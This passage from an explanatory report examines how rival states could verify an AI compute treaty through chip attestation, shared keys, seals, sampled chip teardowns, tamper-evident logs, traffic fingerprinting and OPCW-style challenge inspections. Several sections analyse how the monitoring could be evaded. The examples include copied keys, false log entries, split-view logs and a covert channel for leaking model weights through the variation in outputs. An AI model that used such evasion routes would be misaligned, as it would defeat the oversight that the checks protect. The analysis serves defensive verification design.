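Researchers have already built and tested an exchange much like this for a different purpose. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, wanted to prove to users that an AI agent's answers had passed through a published safety filter. They ran the filter in an isolated part of an Amazon cloud server, not on an AI chip, but the same steps would work for a program that counts operations:

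1. The treaty parties publish the counting program, and each of them computes its hash independently.
2. When the chip loads the program, the hardware records a hash of it before the program starts.
3. The inspecting body sends a fresh challenge number. The program reads the counter and prepares its answer, 3.5 × 10^19 operations.
4. The program hashes the challenge and the answer together. The hardware puts this hash next to the program's own hash and signs both with the chip's key.
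5. The inspecting body checks the signature and the certificate behind it. It compares the program's hash with the one it computed itself, then hashes the challenge and the answer again to confirm that they match.
6. Only then does it compare the answer with the state's declaration.

Jin and colleagues tested their system by changing a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. Producing a signed document took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. At that speed, a single computer could check a report from each of 100,000 chips in under nine minutes.

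These trials did not include an attacker who had the signing key. The researchers say they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. States in a dispute would have no company that they all trust to do this.

A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the key signed exactly these fields after receiving the challenge. If the key has never left the chip and the hardware works as designed, the signature also proves that the published program produced the number. It doesn't prove that the number is right. The safety filter in the experiment caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages in its test set, and the system would have put valid signatures on its wrong results too. A signature also doesn't show whether the chip is at its declared site, what the operations were for, or whether the state has unregistered chips.

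### What silence can show

When a chip does not answer a challenge, the inspecting body knows only that it received no valid reply. To blame the site, it must show that the challenge arrived, perhaps with a signed receipt from a device at the entrance to the data centre's network. Even then, chips break down often enough that one missing reply is weak evidence.

A chip's failure to respond is more informative when the chip is challenged often. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests sending challenges every few seconds, so that the owner has very little time to modify a chip unnoticed. This fails if the owner has copied the chip's key.

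The number of chips that stop responding at once also helps show why they stopped. At a site with 12,500 chips and one fault per thousand chips a day, about a dozen would stop responding on a normal day. If 400 stop together, independent faults could not plausibly explain it, but a failed power line could. The inspecting body would need other evidence, such as the site's electricity readings, to tell whether the chips lost power or were removed.

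When a chip starts responding again, its records could help account for its absence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they are on and off, and that inspectors ask owners to explain the gaps. Baker and colleagues add a counter that would rise whenever the chip ran without approved software. If chip 4711 started responding again after a week with a higher count, its owner could not claim that it had been sitting in a repair shop. Aarne and Petrie recommend that owners send chips that never respond again to a trusted facility for destruction.

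Under some proposals, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission to continue, so a state that broke off contact would soon lose the use of it. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give anyone that power over their computing. In a milder version from Baker and colleagues, the inspected state's own chips would issue the permissions while the inspecting body watched, so inspectors would get information but could not withhold permission.

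### The maker's keys and the owner's hardware

All of this depends on who controls the keys and the hardware. On the H100, according to Ansari, the keys are fixed in the chip during manufacture. Nvidia also issues the certificates and approves the firmware. A government that distrusts the United States has to consider that Nvidia may have kept copies of the keys, or that Washington could order Nvidia to sign firmware that misreports. The accuser has to consider that the accused may have tampered with chips in its own buildings, because physical possession of a chip weakens the protection of today's attestation. The evidence against an accused state could therefore be forged, and a guilty state could falsely claim that it was.

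On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden ways to enter or control a device, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weakened AI chip for China to comply with American export controls, and about two weeks earlier had said Washington would let it resume sales. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown functions.

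Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and a few days later published a statement whose title became its slogan against chip tracking. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly asked some suppliers to pause work on it. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had never come because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

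Outsiders had no good way to judge who was right. A regulator that already distrusted Nvidia had little reason to believe its denial. The regulator had offered no proof, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese laboratories could take an H20 apart, but without Nvidia's confidential design they would have had nothing authoritative to compare it with.

Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require foreign cloud companies to install location software has made it easier to keep suspecting that its chips contain back doors. China's regulator had warned that the US would track chips abroad, and BIS audits will now rely on such tracking. But software that a customer knowingly installs is not a back door, and the requirement doesn't show whether the H20 contained one.

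A treaty with China would probably have to cover Huawei's chips too, and Washington would have as much reason to doubt keys issued by Huawei as Beijing has to doubt Nvidia's. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced similar security features.

### Designs and software that both sides can check

One remedy is for engineers from rival states to review the security parts of the chip together. Aarne and Petrie think adapting a commercial design would be quick, but such designs would often not be secure enough because companies build them for lower stakes and rush to sell them. They prefer open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for small security processors.

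Publication alone may not remove suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention two public American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people suspected the National Security Agency of planting weaknesses. The American standards agency withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014. Part of the suspicion about DES was wrong, because some of the agency's changes had made the standard stronger against one kind of attack. Researchers took more than 15 years to establish this because nobody outside had been told the reasons for the changes. In a joint review, engineers would have to justify each choice to their rivals, who would notice any choice that had no good explanation.

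A small security processor is affordable to design but not to install across the world's AI chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Attaching a separate processor to existing chips would be cheaper. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, having two rival blocs each build a processor raises the security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, which adds $1,500 to a $30,000 chip. Chipmakers will also resist disclosing trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs.

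Software is easier to check. A matching hash shows that chip 4711 runs the file that Nvidia approved, but not what the file does. If the maker publishes the source code and the exact tools and settings for building it, anyone can build the same file and get the same hash. Laboratories in the United States, China and Brazil could each do this without trusting Nvidia's list. Debian, a free operating system, already builds most of its packages this way. This is probably the cheapest of the remedies, and the main obstacle is that makers keep AI chip firmware secret.

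Somebody must also read the code, which is easier if there is little of it. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines, and that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. Some hypervisors, programs that isolate the operating systems running on one computer from each other, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert they interviewed thought such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

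If a maker won't publish its code, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could jointly simulate a compliant boot inside hardware that hides the code and record the resulting hashes. Both sides would still have to trust that hardware, so this would reduce the trust problem but not remove it.

### Keys that no single party controls

Several parties can jointly create a chip's key. For example, the United States, China and a neutral state could each feed a secret random string of ones and zeros into the chip at the factory. The chip combines the strings position by position, writing 1 if an odd number of the three digits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and derives its key from the result. Two parties who pool their strings still cannot predict any digit of the result, because the third party's digit is as likely to flip it as not. The key stays secret as long as one party keeps its string secret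 and the chip doesn't leak.

A dishonest maker could build a chip that ignored the strings and used a key the maker already knew. The parties can test for this by revealing all three strings for a random sample of chips, checking that each chip's public key follows from them, and then discarding those keys. The mathematics is old and takes little computation, but the procedure would have to run for millions of chips a year in factories that were not built for it. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation under an untrusted designer as a remaining problem, though they think it may be solvable.

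Certificates and firmware updates need protection too, because a false certificate can make a fake chip look genuine. A treaty could require signatures from any three of five parties, with the signing key split among them. In a simple scheme, the key is the number 7, hidden in the formula 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². Each party receives one share, which is the formula's value at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. These values are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three shares determine the formula and so the key, but infinitely many formulas of this form fit any two. Real schemes use huge numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key, and the parties can sign without bringing their shares together.

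If a third state thinks each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of joining in a forgery, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would join is about 0.9 per cent. In the earlier table of how far one report can move a sceptic, cutting the probability of forgery from 10 to 1 per cent raised the highest possible belief from 53 to 92 per cent for a state whose belief started at 10 per cent.

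The parties that hold the signing shares need to be independent of one another, so no bloc should hold three. If the United States and two close allies hold three, China will see them as a single potential forger. Any three parties can also block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Even a perfect arrangement would not protect against a key copied from a genuine chip.

Companies that store cryptocurrency already use shared signatures, so the technique is ready. Having several governments approve each large training run is far more ambitious, and it is the only mechanism that Ansari rates as speculative in every form. Nobody has built a prototype, and its supporters have not settled who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one stopped responding. Jointly signing certificates is less demanding, because the parties would do it once per chip or update, when no customer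 is waiting to start work.

### Seals and dismantled chips

Ansari argues that a treaty needs chips that show signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on signs of interference, but does not need chips that are impossible to break into. Even a state with excellent laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of finished chips one at a time. Ansari considers changes to the design or the factory process more dangerous because they appear in every chip from that production run.

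Seals guard against tampering with finished chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* mentions a simple one made of adhesive glitter, which dries in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce. An inspector can photograph the pattern and check the seal against the photograph later. Seals reveal nothing about the work a chip is doing, so the inspected state gives up little by accepting them. Inspectors could start using them now, but housings that could withstand attack by a state's laboratory still need development. Ansari cites an estimate that reaching high physical security could take several years. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, with rival blocs building different layers.

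If a chip leaves the factory with a flaw, sealing it does not remove the flaw. To find such flaws, inspectors have to take chips apart. They remove one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the agreed design. This destroys the chip, so they can only examine a sample.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a state's chips are altered. A randomly chosen chip is then sound with probability 0.99, and *n* chips are all sound with probability 0.99^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

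*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 chips.

The share of altered chips matters a great deal, as the table shows, but the total number of chips hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to dismantle for 95% confidence | Cost of the chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |

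These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises an alteration. If it notices only half of them, the 299 becomes 598. Laboratory work would add to the cost, probably by a lot.

Sampling works well for enforcing a limit on very large training runs. At the speed assumed earlier, a state would need nearly 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in a year. If it hid that run by altering the counters on 8 per cent of its 100,000 declared chips, a sample of 36 would have a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip, and a sample of 299 almost certainly would. Sampling is much less likely to catch tampering with only a few chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that if a single altered chip could defeat the whole system, for example by giving an outsider access to secret data, inspecting samples cannot provide enough protection.

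That report also gives reasons to doubt how much a laboratory can see. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and it is unclear whether anyone could recover the full design from images. No known method proves that two chips are identical. Baker and colleagues would reduce the work by scanning only certain parts, such as the security module. They would also save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, though this would destroy many more chips. The scan should include the memory that holds the start-up firmware, because that firmware measures itself and a malicious version could report a false hash.

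Sampling at the factory could catch alterations earlier. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. They would also install cameras, station a representative of each bloc on site, and allocate devices to customers at random so that a cheat could not arrange to buy its own altered batch.

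The inspected state could use the same methods to look for back doors. If Nvidia had given China an agreed design of the H20's security parts, and a laboratory that both accepted had dismantled a few hundred chips, the two sides would have had results to discuss in 2025. Nvidia still could not have proved that every H20 was free of back doors.

### How far the hardware is from a treaty

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from ready for use to speculative, and judged how well each would serve domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a treaty with many members, or voluntary action by companies. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception because it is both important and ready for use. Software location checks and chip registers need engineering but no fundamental research. The attestation that companies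 already sell is at the same stage, but a version that could resist a hostile state still needs research and development.

The measured quantity is the hardest of the six fields to supply. Ansari compares three designs for counting operations on the chip:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already has performance counters. Reusing them would be cheapest, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined opponent.
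- **Many small security blocks.** One proposal spreads 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across the chip. That is 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for proper protection.
- **A separate guard processor in a sealed housing.** This is easier to protect, but all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through it, and the published work does not yet establish how much it would slow the chip down.

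Ansari relies on estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years until enough chips in use have the feature. For the mechanisms that a treaty needs most, Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. Governments may have only about that long, because they can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari guesses that this leverage could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If work on those mechanisms began in 2027, it would finish between 2033 and 2035, or later.

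As Ansari acknowledges, these are one researcher's ratings of published work, not the result of an expert survey, and secret programmes may be further along. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more hopeful estimate that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, largely by putting separate verification equipment around the chips. The two estimates are compatible because equipment outside the chip can be installed without waiting for new processors to replace the old ones.

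Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research now and not to pass rules that assume it has succeeded. A treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely on registers, seals, inspectors and roughly the attestation that Nvidia sells today. The chip could supply a trustworthy identity and software fingerprint if its key was secure, but not yet a count of operations that both sides could trust.

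## Keeping a record that neither side can alter

A chip's signature covers one report and cannot show which other reports and notices belong with it, so valid reports can still mislead. Suppose the inspecting body accuses a state of breaking the training limit in March and produces 400 valid reports with high operation counts. The state can answer that the inspectors picked the 400 reports with the highest counts out of 100,000 and deleted its notice of 12 March, which warned that a software update had made some counters count each operation twice. The state could also cheat by collecting harmless reports in April and passing them off as March's, if nobody can prove which challenge went out on which day.

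American courts deal with such doubts mainly by questioning people. The Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed by the U.S. Congress, generally bar hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Open Casebook's *803(6) and 902(10): Business Records* reproduces the exception for routine business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time of the event. The company must have made and kept such records as a regular practice, and a custodian or another qualified person must confirm that these conditions were met. For computer logs, a qualified person can certify that the system produces accurate results, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Federal Rules of Evidence*.

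If a business regularly records a certain kind of event, a missing entry can help prove that the event did not happen, unless the other side shows that the records are untrustworthy (Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the wording). Suppose the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example logged every repair but has no entry for its 200 missing GPUs. Prosecutors could use that gap to challenge its claim that the GPUs went back to the factory.

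The exporter's own files give the court more to compare. According to the freight company C.H. Robinson, they include notes, correspondence, contracts and books of account. Exporters must keep them for five years from the latest of several events, one of which is any known diversion of the goods (BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*), so an exporter that learns of a diversion counts from the diversion rather than the sale.

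Courts give weight to records like these because witnesses testify under oath, face cross-examination, and can go to prison for lying. Under a treaty between rival governments, a log's custodian may work for one of them, and that government can forge the log and order the custodian to swear to it. Engineers therefore have to design the record so that alterations can be detected even if the custodian lies.

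### Building the audit trail

In the simplest design, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for logging the actions of AI agents, uses a formula that amounts to

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is the new record, *h*(*i* − 1) is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means writing one after the other, and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters entry 212, in which chip 4711 reported 3.5 × 10^19 operations, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 213. The forger then has to correct entry 213, which changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or inserting an entry breaks the chain in the same way. *NovaFabric* (2026) recounts that the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta introduced the method to date documents.

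A forger who controls the whole log can recompute its hash chain, which takes an ordinary laptop a few seconds for a million entries. The chain therefore helps only if someone else already holds one of its later hashes. Checking an old entry against that hash means going through every entry in between.

A hash tree makes the check much shorter. The log's operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines it with these three values in turn, and compares the result with the root, which would not match if entry 3 were false.

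Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries, which is 2^20, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. If 100,000 chips report once a day, the log reaches that size in ten and a half days. The inspecting body could send Brazil the report from chip 4711 and those 640 bytes, and Brazil could confirm that the report was in the log without seeing the other 1,048,575 entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites research by Crosby and Wallach in which 3 kilobytes of proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

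The operator then publishes the root at fixed times, say every day at noon. Any entry under the noon root of 12 March must have existed by then. If the inspecting body also mixes the previous day's root into its challenge, the chip cannot have signed its answer before that root existed. The two roots date the report to within 24 hours, and hourly roots would narrow this further.

An operator can still cheat by keeping two versions of the log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "split view", in which the operator shows conflicting histories to different readers, and a "rollback", in which it presents an old version that was valid at the time. Each version passes the checks on its own, so readers have to compare what they received. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept by its own operator may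 reveal tampering, but readers have to trust the operator.

Witnesses from several states can do this comparison. Every noon, each witness receives the new root and a short proof that the log has changed since the previous noon only by additions at the end. The witness countersigns the root if the proof is correct, and never signs two roots for the same noon. Witnesses see only hashes, so a state might accept seven foreign governments as witnesses even if it would not show them its records.

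Suppose a root needs signatures from five of the seven witnesses. Two conflicting roots for the same noon would need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, and their signatures would prove which ones. As with shared signing keys, three witnesses could also block the log by refusing to sign, so no bloc should supply more than two of the seven.

Shiina and colleagues also worry that an operator could run two logs on genuine software, recording events in one and showing readers the other. They give the log its own public key and have the reporting software confirm which key the log uses. A treaty could print the key in an annex, so that nobody could later present a second log as the official one.

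### Commit now, reveal later

An inspected state will not want to put the details of its computing into a shared log, even an encrypted one, but it can file a commitment instead. The state writes a record, such as "chip 4711, site C, weather forecasting", adds a long random number, hashes the two together and files only the hash. If inspectors later question the record, the state hands over the record and the random number, and the inspectors check that they produce the filed hash. The state cannot substitute another record without changing the hash.

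The random number keeps others from guessing the committed value. Without it, if a state committed to the number of chips at a site and that number lay between 0 and 100,000, anybody could hash all 100,001 possibilities in well under a second and see which one matched.

Arms control specialists have worked on this idea for decades. A 2005 National Academies report suggested that nuclear states exchange hashes of their full stockpile declarations and reveal them gradually. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, built a working prototype for tracking individual American and Russian warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends the other side a commitment to a record of the event. The record includes the time, place, operation, people responsible and hash of that warhead's previous record. At agreed intervals, the other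 side picks records and asks to see certain fields, such as place and operation.

The owner hashes each field separately and joins the hashes in a small tree, so it can reveal the place without revealing staff names. The other side chooses which records to open, because a state that chose its own could show only the innocent ones. Opening a field can also reveal more than its contents. If a record describes maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, the other side can infer that the warhead was already there at the previous event, since only a transport could have moved it.

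Each country may suspect a weakness in the other's hash function. Perry and Zhukov therefore apply an American function and a Russian one to the same data and put the results side by side, so swapping a record requires breaking both. The combination does less for secrecy, because a reader sees both results and a leak in either function might reveal the contents.

The design also includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a hidden record obeys the treaty's rules without revealing the record. On a rented server, the prototype took about 37 minutes to produce a proof and less than 25 milliseconds to check one. That is fast enough for warheads, which move rarely. Producing a proof for every daily report from 100,000 chips would take about 2,600 such servers running around the clock, so a chip treaty would probably use these proofs only for rarer events such as moves. With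 a hash function designed for such proofs, they would need much less computation, but that function would replace the national standards that each side trusts.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies commit-and-reveal to all traffic entering or leaving an AI data centre. A device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting body, while the inspected state keeps the data.

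The device has to stop each side from cheating the other:

1. A component called a warden overwrites parts of each data packet (the unit in which networks send data) where the operator could hide a message, such as freely chosen port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
2. Some replacement values have to be random. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.
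3. A processor that the inspecting body relies on hashes the packet contents. A passive glass splitter copies the outgoing light to the inspected state, which can confirm that only correct hashes leave.
4. The inspecting body later picks hashes at random. The state has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them by repeating the computation.

Each side can observe the other's components, so they don't need a processor that both trust. As with dismantled chips, checking a random sample of the records is enough. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, though the facility still has to recognise that it is false.

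Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs answering users' requests at full speed would send out up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The inspecting body would need up to 200 petabytes for hashes if it hashed every packet separately, but only 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

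Hashing packets in larger groups also makes their contents harder to guess. A chatbot often sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens. If every hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspecting body could look up the whole conversation in a table of hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single machine with the speed of specialised Bitcoin hardware could recover plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

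Nobody has built the device. The only test was a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues say that other engineers have already built the main components at such speeds, and that Germany's stock exchange uses similar network taps to timestamp trades. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Skilled attackers would still need to test it.

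The design leaves one large gap, because AI models' answers vary slightly and an operator can hide information in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through even with checks that repeat the computation. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An operator that faked hardware failures to send signals could transmit only about 1,000 bits a day. Removing the variation in answers would close most of this gap, and some developers have already published software that does so.

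The device also does not prevent forbidden work inside the building. It is meant to make the results hard to send out, which works only if they have no other route. A finished model fits on a hard drive, so someone would still have to check what people carry out.

### What else belongs in the log

The double-counting software update shows why chip reports need other records alongside them. The parties should log ordinary events on the day they happen, before anybody knows which will matter in a dispute.

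| Event | What the entry should contain | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Old and new hashes, who approved it, which chips | Did the new software cause a jump in the count? |
| Repair | The chip's public key, the fault, who took it away | Was the missing chip really at the factory? |
| Move | Both sites, times, carrier, seal numbers | Did every chip that left also arrive? |
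| Outage | Start, end, affected chips, electricity readings | Did the chips lose power, or did someone remove them? |
| Inspector visit | Names, rooms, equipment, chips queried, seals checked | Did the inspectors interfere with the chips? |
| Challenge | Time sent, receipt, faults in the inspecting body's servers | Did the chip ever receive the challenge? |

The inspecting body also has to commit to its own entries, because the accused state will cite the body's mistakes among its explanations. If a server crashes on 12 March, the body should log the crash that day, not after the state complains.

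Physical objects need a paper trail linked to the log. Suppose chip 4711 needs repair. An inspector first queries it to get a signed final report, or photographs the processor if the chip no longer works. Staff from both sides then put the chip in a box with a glitter seal and photograph the seal, and the photograph's hash goes into the log that day. Everyone who takes the box signs a custody form with the time and the seal number. At the repair centre, someone compares the seal with the photograph before opening the box. After the repair, the inspector queries the chip again. If the new report is signed with the same key, the same chip has come back, provided nobody has copied the key. If the repair centre replaced the processor, the log entry has to mark the old key as retired and register the new one.

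The form should identify the chip by its key wherever possible, rather than by a sticker. Inspectors also need custody records for chips they take away to dismantle. The inspected state will want custody records for the inspecting body's equipment too, since it could contain a hidden transmitter.

### How long to keep it

Hashes take little storage, even over decades. If 100,000 chips each report daily, keeping one 32-byte hash per report takes about 1.2 gigabytes a year. Perry and Zhukov estimate about 22 gigabytes for 10,000 warhead events a day over 30 years, including the answers to challenges.

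The data behind the hashes are harder to keep, because users' requests may contain medical records or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such data in the owner's own country, perhaps for only a few days if no discrepancy appears. They also suggest keeping only a small sample, which the inspecting body would pick from the hashes without seeing the contents. They estimate that storing usage data would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as processing them with a large model, so privacy is a stronger reason than cost to delete them.

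If the state deletes the data too early, nobody can open the commitment. The OPCW needed more than nine years to report on one attack in Syria, and a chip dispute could also take years. A reasonable compromise might be to keep chip reports, event entries and custody forms for the life of the treaty and some years after, but raw traffic for only 90 days. The state would have to stop deleting the relevant data as soon as the inspecting body asked a question. Otherwise, a state under suspicion could argue about procedure until the 90 days ran out.

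Hash functions also become insecure over time. The American standards agency published SHA-1 in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Before that happens to the treaty's hash function, the operator should rehash the whole log with a newer function and have the witnesses sign the new root.

### False entries and innocent gaps

The worst weakness is that an entry can be false when it is filed. If the state logs chip 4711 as switched off in storage room B while it is training a model in another building, the chain, the tree and seven witnesses will keep the false entry unchanged. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system relies on accurate data, but argue that the United States and Russia have good reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate. A fake second database could cause them to lose track of a weapon, and foreign intelligence might notice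 the inconsistencies. The incentive is weaker for chips. Losing track of 400 GPUs costs about $12 million, which a government might accept for an advantage in AI.

A permanent log still makes lying harder, because the liar has to record a story the same day, before knowing what inspectors will find. North Korea could adjust its account of the plutonium as the laboratory results came in. If it had filed daily operating records with foreign witnesses, it would have had to make every new version fit the old entries. But exposing a false entry takes evidence from outside the log, such as an inspector's visit to room B or the site's electricity readings.

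Unlogged events are a similar problem. In an American court, a missing record of a repair can help prove that no repair took place, partly because companies usually have no reason to leave repairs out. But a state hiding a violation has a strong reason to leave it out of the record, so an omission is strong evidence only when the treaty required an entry and other evidence shows that the event happened.

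Records can also have gaps for innocent reasons. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a train carrying a Russian warhead that must arrive within 72 to 80 hours. A blizzard buries the track and delays the train by a day. Russia cannot prove that the trip followed the rules, so it marks the record as an exception and reveals its explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission. Shiina and colleagues note that users may be unable to tell an attack on a log from a crash or accidental data loss. A guilty state can therefore stage a disk failure to hide a violation, and an innocent state may have to explain a real failure. Keeping copies in several places, including encrypted copies abroad, would make both situations less common.

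An outage of the log also weakens the dates. If a site loses its connection for three days, its entries stay in order, but the operator has three days to write whatever it likes. The witnesses can date those entries only to some time between the last root before the outage and the first one after it. As a simple precaution, the operator can read a root to the witnesses over the telephone while the network is down, since a root is only 64 characters in the usual notation.

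## From a discrepancy to a finding against a state

When a site's log has a three-day gap, or a chip stops responding, the treaty needs a procedure for deciding what that means. A discrepancy is any mismatch between a declaration and the evidence. A finding is a formal conclusion that a violation did or did not occur, and only a body that the treaty authorises can reach one. Before a finding, inspectors have to hear the inspected state's explanation and collect evidence before anyone removes it. These aims conflict because a state given ten days to prepare an explanation could also use that time to move chips.

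The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW oversees, has one of the most detailed procedures for moving from a discrepancy to a finding against a state, and a chip treaty could copy much of it.

### Clarification and challenge inspection

Three bodies share the work at the OPCW. All 193 member states sit in the Conference, which normally meets once a year. The Conference elects 41 of them to the Executive Council, which handles disputes in the meantime. The Technical Secretariat is the professional staff, including the inspectors, and a Director-General runs it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives a state that doubts another's compliance several options:

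1. It can ask the other state directly. The other state has 10 days to reply, and has to explain how its information resolves the doubt.
2. It can ask through the Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours. The deadline for the reply is again 10 days.
3. If the reply is inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General appoint experts, who examine the available data and write a factual report.
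4. If the state is still not satisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. Once 60 days have passed without a resolution, it can request one of the whole Conference.
5. At any time, it can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in the other state's territory.

The rule for stopping a challenge inspection favours the accuser. The Council has 12 hours to cancel one as frivolous or abusive, which takes the votes of 31 states, three-quarters of all its members. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If an inspection needed a majority in favour, the accused could block it just by persuading 21 members to abstain.

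The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for inspecting a state that another state has accused. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and no inspector may come from either state. It must let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the team can then stay for 84 hours. The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its offices and a final report, with the facts and an assessment of how well the state cooperated, within 30 days of the end of the inspection. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

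In a chemical weapons inspection, up to five days can pass between notice and access, which is too long for chips. Nerve agents leave traces that inspectors can find in soil or on a wiped surface, but a removed GPU leaves only an empty slot. A few trucks could remove 250 servers overnight. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state has to start recording vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors can later check departing vehicles. But they may not search people or private cars, so someone could carry a GPU out in a rucksack. A chip treaty would need faster access, or a rule against removing anything from the racks after the notice arrives.

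### How often states have used it

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have preferred improvised missions, such as those to Syria, Iraq and Ukraine. One likely reason is that the accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can advertise the result for years.

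In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Some officials and analysts have long worried that the right to request one will stop deterring anyone if no state uses it.

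Disuse also leaves preparations for inspections unfinished. By May 2025, 51 member states had not said where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its inspectors could use. In a dispute, either gap could delay a team whose deadlines are set in hours. A chip treaty could require each state to settle such details before its membership takes effect.

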